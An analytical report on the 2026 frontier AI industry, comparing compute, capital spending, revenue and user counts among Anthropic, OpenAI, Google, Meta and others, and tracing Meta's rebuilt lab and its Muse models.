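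Meta and Google could move chips to their AI labs faster than a rival could build a data center. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it had given 80 percent of them to its lab, the lab would have had about 1.5 million, including rented chips, which is more than the median estimate for Anthropic. The move would have been expensive, since Meta's recommendation systems earn money immediately and a better model might not. Google is less free to move chips it has promised to cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve and must rent more chips when they need them, often from companies that train competing models.

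### Capital expenditure and purchase commitments in 2026

In 2025, according to Epoch AI, capital expenditure was about $110 billion at Microsoft, $90 billion at Google and $72 billion at Meta. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent the most, though a good part of it went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. The two biggest spenders, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use, so capital expenditure is a better guide to who will supply compute than to who is trying to build the best model.

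The totals kept rising in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By the end of July, Morales' *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) put the figure for big technology companies at $745 billion.

Even Alphabet, Google's parent, can no longer cover its capital spending with cash from its operations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and sold both shares and debt. To meet its plan for the year, it would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its spending in the second half of 2026 would then exceed its total for 2025.

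Companies also sign contracts for equipment, power and buildings that suppliers will deliver later. These purchase commitments give an idea of how much compute a company expects to need. Alphabet's commitments and similar obligations rose from $811 billion at the end of June (Chang, 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*) to $1.08 trillion three months later (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

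*Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Apple's commitments at $57 billion in August and Google's at $811 billion, 14 times as much. A company planning to train and serve frontier models on Google's scale would need far larger commitments than Apple's.

Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion and OpenAI's $750 billion are close to Alphabet's, although both companies are far smaller. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic expects to pay $448 billion, about half of its total, before the end of 2030. In September, Parekh cited only $517 billion for Anthropic. That figure came from press reports about its compute deals, while the $895 billion came from its own filing, so the difference overstates how much Anthropic signed for in the two months between them.

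Comparisons between companies need similar care. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, points out that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count their commitments differently. Adding the figures would also count some equipment twice. For example, when Anthropic agrees to rent capacity from Google, Google may order chips to provide it, and both companies then report a commitment for the same hardware.

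### Are OpenAI and Anthropic gaining share?

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would take a growing share of the world's compute. The two companies used about 15 to 20 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled, and fast-growing revenue would let both companies keep renting more. In You's simple illustration, a combined share that started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

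Epoch AI estimates that during 2025 compute use grew about 5.7 times at Anthropic, 4.5 times at OpenAI, 4.0 times at Meta's lab, 3.8 times at Google DeepMind and 3.0 times at SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the five-lab total rose from 41 to 48 percent.

Yet the effective number of competitors fell only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.5. Anthropic started well behind, so its growth made the labs more equal and offset the growth of OpenAI's share. The 2024 estimates are even less certain than the later ones (DeepMind's interval runs from 0.21 to 0.78 million), but they show no sign that compute was concentrating in two labs.

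The best evidence for 2026 is spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reports that in April, OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion during the year, which would leave about $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have passed that by the end of September. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

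The world's compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Both companies' spending therefore grew faster than that capacity, but higher prices could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by around 30 percent. OpenAI gained share only if its average cost per unit of compute rose by less than 15 percent (its spending tripled, and 3 divided by 2.6 is 1.15). The increase was probably smaller than that, because OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts and newer chips do more work per dollar.

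Anthropic's growth exceeded the world total by a wider margin, but it also paid more for compute. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* reports that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion it spent in the third quarter went to short-term compute, which cost much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. If the short-term price was double, the $9.9 billion bought about three-quarters of the compute it would have bought at the long-term price, which reduces fourfold growth to about threefold. That is still faster than the world total, so You's forecast appears to have held through most of 2026.

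How quickly the share grows is much less certain. If the pair's compute quadruples each year and the world's grows 2.6 times, their share doubles in about a year and seven months. If theirs only triples each year, doubling takes almost five years. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the world's rate is unlikely to change suddenly.

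The revenue half of the argument has weakened since the spring, when Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than tripled in three months. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, calculates that quarterly revenue rose by 141 percent in the second quarter but by 45 percent in the third, with hardly any growth between July and September. Over the same two quarters, spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic can't keep increasing its compute spending faster than its revenue without outside money.

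So far that money has been available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, and Anthropic has since raised more through its stock market listing. After a few more years of fourfold growth, the world's supply of chips would become a harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that once the two companies used most of that supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital expenditure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

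Their rivals are also adding compute quickly. SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own lab in mid-2026, nearly double the figure six months earlier, even after it began renting capacity to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is double the previous quarter's shipments and more than OpenAI's entire use at the end of 2025. Most of those chips probably go to Google, which must choose between giving them to DeepMind and renting them to customers such as Anthropic.

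## Users, customers and revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the money that businesses pay for direct access to models, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times OpenAI's. ChatGPT has the most users, but its closest rivals by that measure are Google's and Meta's assistants, which reach people through products they already use.

### How many people use each assistant

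ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites a Bloomberg report from early December. In February it had 900 million. Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026), an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, already put the figure at 1.2 billion on November 3, up 200 million in two months. ChatGPT therefore gained about 100 million weekly users between February and early September.

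The figures below come from the companies' own announcements. Those for Meta and Microsoft are more than a year old, so today's audiences may be larger or smaller.

| Product | Users | Counted | Date | How people usually get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 | They choose it |
| Gemini | 900 million | Monthly | May 2026 | Its own app, Android and other Google products |
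| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook |
| Microsoft's Copilots | 150 million | Monthly | October 2025 | Mostly inside Windows and Office |
| X and Grok together | 600 million | Monthly | January 2026 | Inside the social network X, or Grok's own app |

A monthly count includes anyone who opened the product at least once that month, so it is always at least as high as a weekly count of the same product. ChatGPT's monthly audience in May must have been larger than Gemini's 900 million, because ChatGPT had between 900 million and 1 billion users a week. The figure for Grok is an upper limit, because it includes people who read posts on X and never use the assistant. Claude is an assistant that people choose to use, and its reach is easier to judge from business surveys than from consumer counts.

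Many people use several assistants, so these user counts overlap and can't give market shares or an effective number of competitors.

### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue figures come from the filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $4.6 billion for the first quarter.

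OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports the figures for the first two quarters, and Pejic reports those for the third.

| Revenue, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
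|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | about 10 | about 22.4 |
| Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter. Both have since grown at about the same rate, so the gap has widened in dollars but stayed about the same in percentage terms.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses differ far more than their revenues. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. If OpenAI's loss was 24 times as large, as Pejic says, it was about $13.6 billion, more than its revenue. The multiple is approximate because the two companies' accounting differs.

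Few other companies report revenue from AI models separately. A chart in Stewart's October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which accompanies research by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu, shows annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies combined. The effective number of competitors among those eight is about 2.3, so revenue supports the two-company claim better than compute does. However, the chart omits Google, whose Gemini sales are mixed with those of its other cloud and office products.

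### Why OpenAI's annualized figures range from $50 billion to $70 billion

A run rate, or annualized figure, is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it depends heavily on the date. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026, while Parekh wrote in late November that OpenAI was "headed to about $70 billion".

Sacra's figure makes more sense as an annual run rate from the autumn than as revenue for the calendar year. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in nine months, so reaching $50 billion for the year would require another $27.6 billion in the fourth quarter, almost three times its third-quarter revenue. The third quarter's $10 billion is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If revenue grew steadily by 50 percent over the quarter, the rate at the end of September was about 1.22 times that average, or $49 billion.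 Another quarter of the same growth would bring it to $73 billion at the end of December. Both published figures could therefore be right if they describe dates about three months apart.

The higher figure assumes that growth continues, but there is some evidence against that. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks payments by American businesses that use Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software. In October their spending on OpenAI's models grew by only 2.1 percent, and on Anthropic's by 0.5 percent. At 2.1 percent a month, OpenAI's run rate would be about $52 billion at the end of the year. But Ramp's data leave out consumers and foreign customers, and the number of people paying for ChatGPT has risen sharply since February. The true figure probably lies between the two.

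Companies also calculate run rates in different ways. Sacra reports that OpenAI's run rate had reached $40 billion in July. If that was the rate for the whole month and revenue kept growing, third-quarter revenue should have exceeded $10 billion. OpenAI may have based the July figure on the last days of the month, or included subscriptions it had sold but not yet recorded as revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief told employees that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, which, taken literally, compares a yearly rate with three months of sales. Quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparing the two companies.

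### The Menlo survey of business spending

The 55 percent figure for Anthropic that Pejic used against OpenAI comes from *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on business spending. It is Anthropic's share of spending on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. Customers usually pay by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9.

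Using those shares, the effective number of competitors is:

1 / (0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09²) = 1 / 0.407 ≈ 2.5

This calculation treats the remaining 5 percent as many tiny companies, but giving it all to one company barely changes the result. The same calculation for the previous year gives 3.4 to 3.6, depending on how the remaining 12 percent was divided. By this measure, the market lost the equivalent of one competitor in a year, mostly because of Google's decline.

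Menlo based the report partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted from September 8 to 26, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The respondents together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Menlo combines their answers with its own estimates. In the previous edition, Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), it described a model that estimates the market's size by adding up its parts, including APIs.

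Dubach explains in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* that buyers decided for themselves which budget items counted as generative AI for the 2025 edition of Menlo's report. That edition estimated 2025 spending at $37 billion, but the 2026 report puts it at $33 billion, possibly because it uses a narrower definition. Growth to Menlo's $176.8 billion is 5.4 times using the newer figure, but 4.8 times using the older one.

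A few large customers also dominate the totals. According to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026), average spending was 4.7 times the previous year's, while the median was only 2.2 times. Among Ramp's customers, Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The median business spends $16 per employee a month on AI, compared with $10,200 for the median business in the top 1 percent. Menlo's respondents are probably more alike than Ramp's customers, but the top 1 percent of a sample of 400 is four companies, and a few heavy users of Claude could still shift the shares by several points.

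The API figures exclude chatbot subscriptions, AI bundled with office software, and consumer use. This is especially a problem for Google because, as Pejic points out, much of its business AI is part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud. Google's 9 percent therefore covers only one of the ways it sells Gemini. The survey was also limited to American companies.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about its figures, but revenue figures from other sources also suggest that Anthropic leads OpenAI among businesses. Businesses provide a little over half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra, or somewhat more than $5 billion in the third quarter. Even if a third of Anthropic's $17 billion came from consumers, its business revenue would be about twice OpenAI's. Menlo's ratio of 55 to 31 is slightly less favorable to Anthropic.

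### Different surveys, different leaders

Other surveys of American businesses rank the companies very differently, mainly because they count customers and not dollars.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of API spending (Menlo Ventures, September) | 55% | 31% | 9% | – |
| Ramp businesses that pay the company (Kharazian, October) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | – |
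| Largest companies that approve or use its assistant (Morning Consult, July) | 20% | 44% | 47% | 73% |
| Companies that name it as their main platform for agents (Marshall, August) | 11% | 33% | 24% | – |

The third row comes from Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey of 3,003 managers, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. The same pollster did the fieldwork for Menlo two months later, so the difference between Claude's 20 percent and Anthropic's 55 percent comes more from the questions than from the pollster. A company that approves Copilot for its staff counts once, however many of them use it, and so does a software company that runs Claude all day and may spend millions on it.

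The last row comes from Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of 75 companies that had OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 used them as their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. The samples are small, and the question was about the software that coordinates agents, which can run on another company's models. Still, the results suggest that many of Anthropic's customers buy its models without committing to its other products.

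Customers often buy from both leaders. Kharazian reports that 56.8 percent of Ramp businesses pay for AI. Since 44.8 percent pay Anthropic and 40.6 percent pay OpenAI, at least 28.6 percent pay both, which is about half of all paying businesses. Paying both makes it easier to move spending from one company to the other when a better model appears.

### Whether distribution lets a late company catch up

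Google, Meta and Microsoft can offer an assistant to people who never looked for one, and Apple puts Siri on every iPhone. If distribution alone were enough, a company with a late or weaker model could catch up by adding it to products people already have.

The best evidence for this idea comes from small businesses. Morning Consult found that 55 percent of businesses of all sizes, most with fewer than 100 employees, approve or use Gemini, compared with 48 percent for ChatGPT and 45 percent for Copilot. Many small firms already use Google's email and documents, so they probably don't have to buy Gemini separately. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) also puts Google first, with 68 percent of organizations using Google Cloud or Gemini in production and 41 percent using OpenAI, but the Google figure includes companies that only rent its servers.

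People don't necessarily use an assistant much just because it is available. In October 2025 Microsoft said that 900 million people a month used some AI feature in its products, six times as many as used one of its Copilot assistants. ChatGPT, which people mostly have to seek out, passed a billion weekly users in under four years, whereas Facebook took eight and a half to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found from the company's own data that users also return more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have ChatGPT. An independent count of how many days a month the same people open each assistant would measure use much better than any of these figures.

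Web search allows a closer comparison, since Google is the default on most phones and browsers. OpenAI told Big Technology that ChatGPT handles about 20 percent as many searches as Google. It counts a search whenever ChatGPT looks something up on the web to answer a user, which may not match how Google counts. If the figure is right, Google still handles five-sixths of the two services' combined searches, so its default position has protected it well. But ChatGPT has gained the other sixth in four years, even though people had to choose it.

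Business buyers seem to care more about quality than convenience. Among the largest companies that changed their AI tools in the past year, 49 percent told Morning Consult that better models were a major reason. Thirty-six percent of the largest companies may replace a main platform within the next year. The share of Ramp businesses paying SpaceX rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 percent, which Kharazian credits to its coding tools and a popular agent. Default placement in offices contributed little to SpaceX's recent growth.

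Distribution therefore looks most useful to a company whose model is already close to the best. Google can gain hundreds of millions of users for a competitive Gemini model faster than a startup could. Meta or Microsoft can use the same advantage to win a large audience for a weaker model, but there is little evidence that distribution wins the heavy, paid use that brought Anthropic its revenue.

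### Revenue and model quality

Business spending follows capability to some extent. On Ramp, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of spending in October, although cheaper models were available. But the two companies' best models were tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, soon after a quarter in which Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. Much of that difference probably comes from software development. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the Ramp spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, and Anthropic's models have tended to score best in coding.

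For a similar reason, Google's fall to 9 percent of API spending is weak evidence about the quality of its models. Menlo finished its survey in September, when Google's promised flagship was months late, and Gemini 4 didn't come within three points of the leaders until October. User counts are even weaker evidence about the best models. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users don't pay, so the size of its audience mainly reflects how useful the free version is.

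A company's revenue can suffer even while its models improve. Lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Open-weight models account for 19 percent of the tokens American businesses use but only 4 percent of what they spend on models, because they cost about a fifth as much per token.

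## Meta: a rebuilt lab with its own data centers

Meta's AI models fell behind in 2025 even though the company had money, chips and billions of users. It rebuilt its lab, and by October 2026 its best model was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. This is good evidence that a large company can get close to the leaders again in little more than a year, though Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models the following month.

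### From Llama to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta first competed by giving its models away. According to Kan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B were among the best open-weight models when Meta released them. The next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. *Life After Llama* reports that critics alleged its training data contained benchmark answers. A Meta executive denied at the time that the company had trained on test sets (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025, SemiAnalysis judged Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, a failure. The benchmark dispute is a reason to give outside tests of Meta's later models more weight than the company's own.

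In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Kan and colleagues regard the investment as mainly a way to hire Wang and Scale's best researchers. Meta spent at least $1 billion more to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the end of that month it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from rivals, most of them from OpenAI, and some of its offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta named its new AI unit Meta Superintelligence Labs.

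### The first Muse models and the retreat from open weights

The lab named its models Muse. The table lists the main releases, with Llama 4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Who could use it at launch | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Anyone | Yes |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Users of Meta's AI app and website, selected developers | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | The same users, developers in the United States | No |
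| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | By October 2026 | Anyone | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Developers, subscribers to Meta's coding tool | No |
| Muse Ember | November 2026 | Developers | No |

Meta had spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the lab before its first release, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Independent tests showed Muse Spark closing the gap to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But Kan and colleagues found that it trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time, on most benchmarks. Meta had stopped publishing its own weights. The company acknowledged that Muse Spark had weaknesses in coding and long tasks.

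Meta's more important claim was that its new training method needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick's to reach the same performance. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their results to compare how much compute different methods need. If the saving holds for large models, each of Meta's chips became far more useful for training. However, the leading labs don't publish how much compute their best models take, so the comparison can't show whether Meta had caught up with them in efficiency.

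Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model Meta sold access to. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) announced it on July 9 along with the Meta Model API. In *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*, de Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) say developers had been asking for access since April. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and China's GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Kan and colleagues tried it before release and judged it about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since at least February. Some of their engineers found that it ignored warnings instead of fixing them, and they did not plan to move any of their own work to it.

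In August Meta partly returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, which means it trained Glimmer on the larger model's output. Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a stronger model. Fortune (2026) reports that in an essay released the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needs open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the announcement as another change of direction in a struggling strategy.

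Meta seems to have kept its promise, since Zuckerberg told investors in October that the company had released the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open. But its strongest models remain closed. Keeping them closed fits Meta's new business, because hosting firms could undercut its prices if they could download the same models for free. Meta's open models may be useful to developers but reveal little about how close the company is to the frontier.

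### What improved in Muse Wonder

On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Developers could use Muse Wonder through the API, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, could use the Full version. In Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". The Decoder had already called Muse Spark Meta's first frontier model in April, so Meta's standard for the term had become stricter than The Decoder's.

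Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to a larger base model, the model after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. To test the effect, Meta ran Muse Wonder Full and the older Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort. At each level, it compared each model's score on the kinds of tasks Meta had targeted in later training with its average score on untargeted tasks. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks as effort increased. When the two had the same score on targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones.

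This is relevant to the old complaint about Llama 4, since a model that had only learned to pass particular tests should do worse when the tasks change. The evidence is still fairly weak. Meta chose both sets of tasks, and some of the untargeted ones may closely resemble the targeted ones. The two models may differ in later training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model. A better test would give a small and a large base model identical later training.

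Meta trained both new models at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale site in Ohio. Kan and colleagues describe Prometheus as 27 data centers on six campuses, five within 6 kilometers of each other and the sixth 75 to 80 kilometers away. Meta spread the site out because supplying power and cooling for hundreds of megawatts in one place is difficult.

Distance between data centers can slow training. Signals take 1 to 10 microseconds to travel within one group of Meta's machines, but at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometers away. During the first stage of training, chips must repeatedly combine their results before they continue, and long delays would leave them idle. Meta can keep that work in one region and spread reinforcement learning across distant sites, where groups of chips can attempt tasks separately and send back results later.

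### Meta's comparisons and outside tests

Meta's published results put Muse Wonder Full ahead of its rivals on some tests and behind on others. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports these results from the model card, the technical document published with the model:

| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Best-scoring rival reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, all criteria met | 13.1% | 8.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
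| SWE-Marathon, long software projects | 57.5% | 46.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from scratch | 59% | 70.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Opus 5.5 also won on a health test and a computer-use test. Meta ran some of the rival models itself and acknowledges in its model card that it may not have chosen the best prompts and tools for them. The SWE-Marathon lead is especially uncertain because some rivals' scores came from a public leaderboard where the models used different coding tools.

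The Artificial Analysis index is better evidence because an outside firm, rather than Meta, picks and runs the tests. Riley reports that Opus 5.5 scored 58, two points ahead of Muse Wonder Full. Meta's model was therefore close to the best models in October on a broad measure. Meta had not yet published the full safety report it promised for the model.

On November 9 Meta added Muse Ember, its smallest model, for repetitive work such as extracting data from documents. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis scored Ember at 35.8, close to the 36.2 it gave Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Meta estimates that Ember cost 14 cents per task and Haiku 41 cents. Haiku scored 34.9 to Ember's 27.2 on a test of whether code is good enough to add to a real project.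 Ember could win customers who need millions of simple tasks done cheaply, but it doesn't bring Meta closer to the frontier.

### The SemiAnalysis forecast

In July, Kan and colleagues argued that Meta had the best chance of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, because it was on course to be world-class in data, talent and compute. They told subscribers the same day, in a note they quoted publicly in August, that Meta and SpaceX would both probably pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026. The Chinese news report *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*, by 卜, gave the deadline as six months, which would be early January 2027.

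Meta planned to have 7 gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and 14 in 2027, and it expected to spend as much as $145 billion in 2026. The report by 卜 also cites these figures, which come from an internal Meta memo seen by Reuters and described in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* by Paul, Cherney and Nellis.

**Power.** The 7 gigawatts is a total, not the amount Meta planned to add in one year. A longer version of the Reuters report, published by teiss (2026), says that Meta had added 1 gigawatt in the first half of 2026 and expected to add another 2.5, so it must have started the year with about 3.5. Much of that probably ran ordinary servers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run about as much AI compute as Meta, so Meta's AI chips probably needed only a little over half of its power.

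To reach 7 gigawatts, Meta had to build two and a half times as fast in the second half of the year as in the first. Its capital expenditure rose by only 13 percent between the second and third quarters, but that understates its growth because it also rents capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart estimate in *Meta Compute* (2026) that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from other companies in the first half of 2026.

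Those contracts also make the 2027 target more believable, though Meta would have to add 7 gigawatts in a year, twice its planned addition for 2026. Meta has five sites under development, each of at least a gigawatt. Installing the chips may take longer than putting up the buildings. According to the memo, adopting the newest processors "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time".

Meta has largely kept to its spending plan. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital expenditure of $31 billion in the second quarter and $34.9 billion in the third. In October Meta raised its forecast for the year from $130–145 billion to $135–145 billion. To reach that range, it would need to spend at least $38 billion in the fourth quarter, unless it spent more in the first quarter than in the second.

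**Training tasks.** Kan and colleagues considered data Meta's most underrated advantage. In May the company assigned about 3,000 engineers to work full-time on building tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a realistic problem, software in which the model can work on it, and a way to check the answer. The model learns nothing if a task is too easy or so hard that it never succeeds. A good task for a frontier model can take an experienced engineer a week.

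Meta also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. The recordings show how people do their jobs, which helps engineers avoid artificial problems. Thousands of recordings of similar work can help an AI model draft the rules for grading that work. After employees objected, Meta strengthened privacy protections and let them pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time.

Working 40 hours a week, Meta's 3,000 engineers would produce about 1.6 million hours of work in a quarter. By comparison, Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data, logged 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. The engineers' work may have contributed to Muse Wonder's strong results on long coding projects, but the larger base model could also explain them.

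**It is unclear whether Meta has passed Google.** In September, the two companies' best models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were too close to rank. Both companies released much stronger models in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders on the Epoch index, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. The indexes use different scales, so these gaps don't establish which model was better.

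Kan and colleagues were right that Meta could improve quickly. They said that even in a good case it wouldn't match Anthropic or OpenAI until the end of the year. Muse Wonder came close to matching them in October, but both companies released stronger models in November. Kan and colleagues were much less accurate about Google. In August they expected Gemini 4 to do nothing to reverse Google's decline, but it brought the company close to the lead.

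### How Meta plans to pay for its models

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to the translated earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), so Meta can fund a lab for years before its models earn much. AI also supports the advertising business directly, and Meta is testing whether Muse Wonder can improve its recommendation systems. A better model could therefore pay for part of its cost even if nobody outside Meta bought access.

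The main consumer product is Muse, a personal agent that can shop, plan trips and work with a person's email and calendar. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Zuckerberg told investors that about a quarter of them use it on a given day and more than a quarter shop with it, with an average order above $200. Meta plans to keep the basic version free, take a commission from merchants and charge heavy users a subscription.

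At that rate, Muse has about 2.5 million daily users, while Meta's apps together have 3.64 billion. Meta could offer the agent to far more people, but running it is still expensive, and the company hasn't launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expects Muse to use compute at least ten times as efficiently within a year. Until that happens, inference costs limit Meta's distribution advantage, because they rise with every new free user.

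Meta can earn more from its models by selling access to developers and businesses. Training is a large fixed cost, as Zuckerberg told investors, so once a model exists, Meta can profit from any customer who pays more than the cost of running it. Meta first sold API access in July and has since extended it beyond the United States. It entered the market late, when Anthropic had just finished a quarter with $11.6 billion in revenue.

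Meta still buys AI from competitors. Its finance chief listed payments for other companies' tokens among the reasons costs rose in the third quarter. In July, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Meta was in final talks to run private copies of Claude for its staff. This suggests that Meta's engineers did not yet find Muse good enough for everything, although a company can train a strong model and still prefer a rival's for some work.

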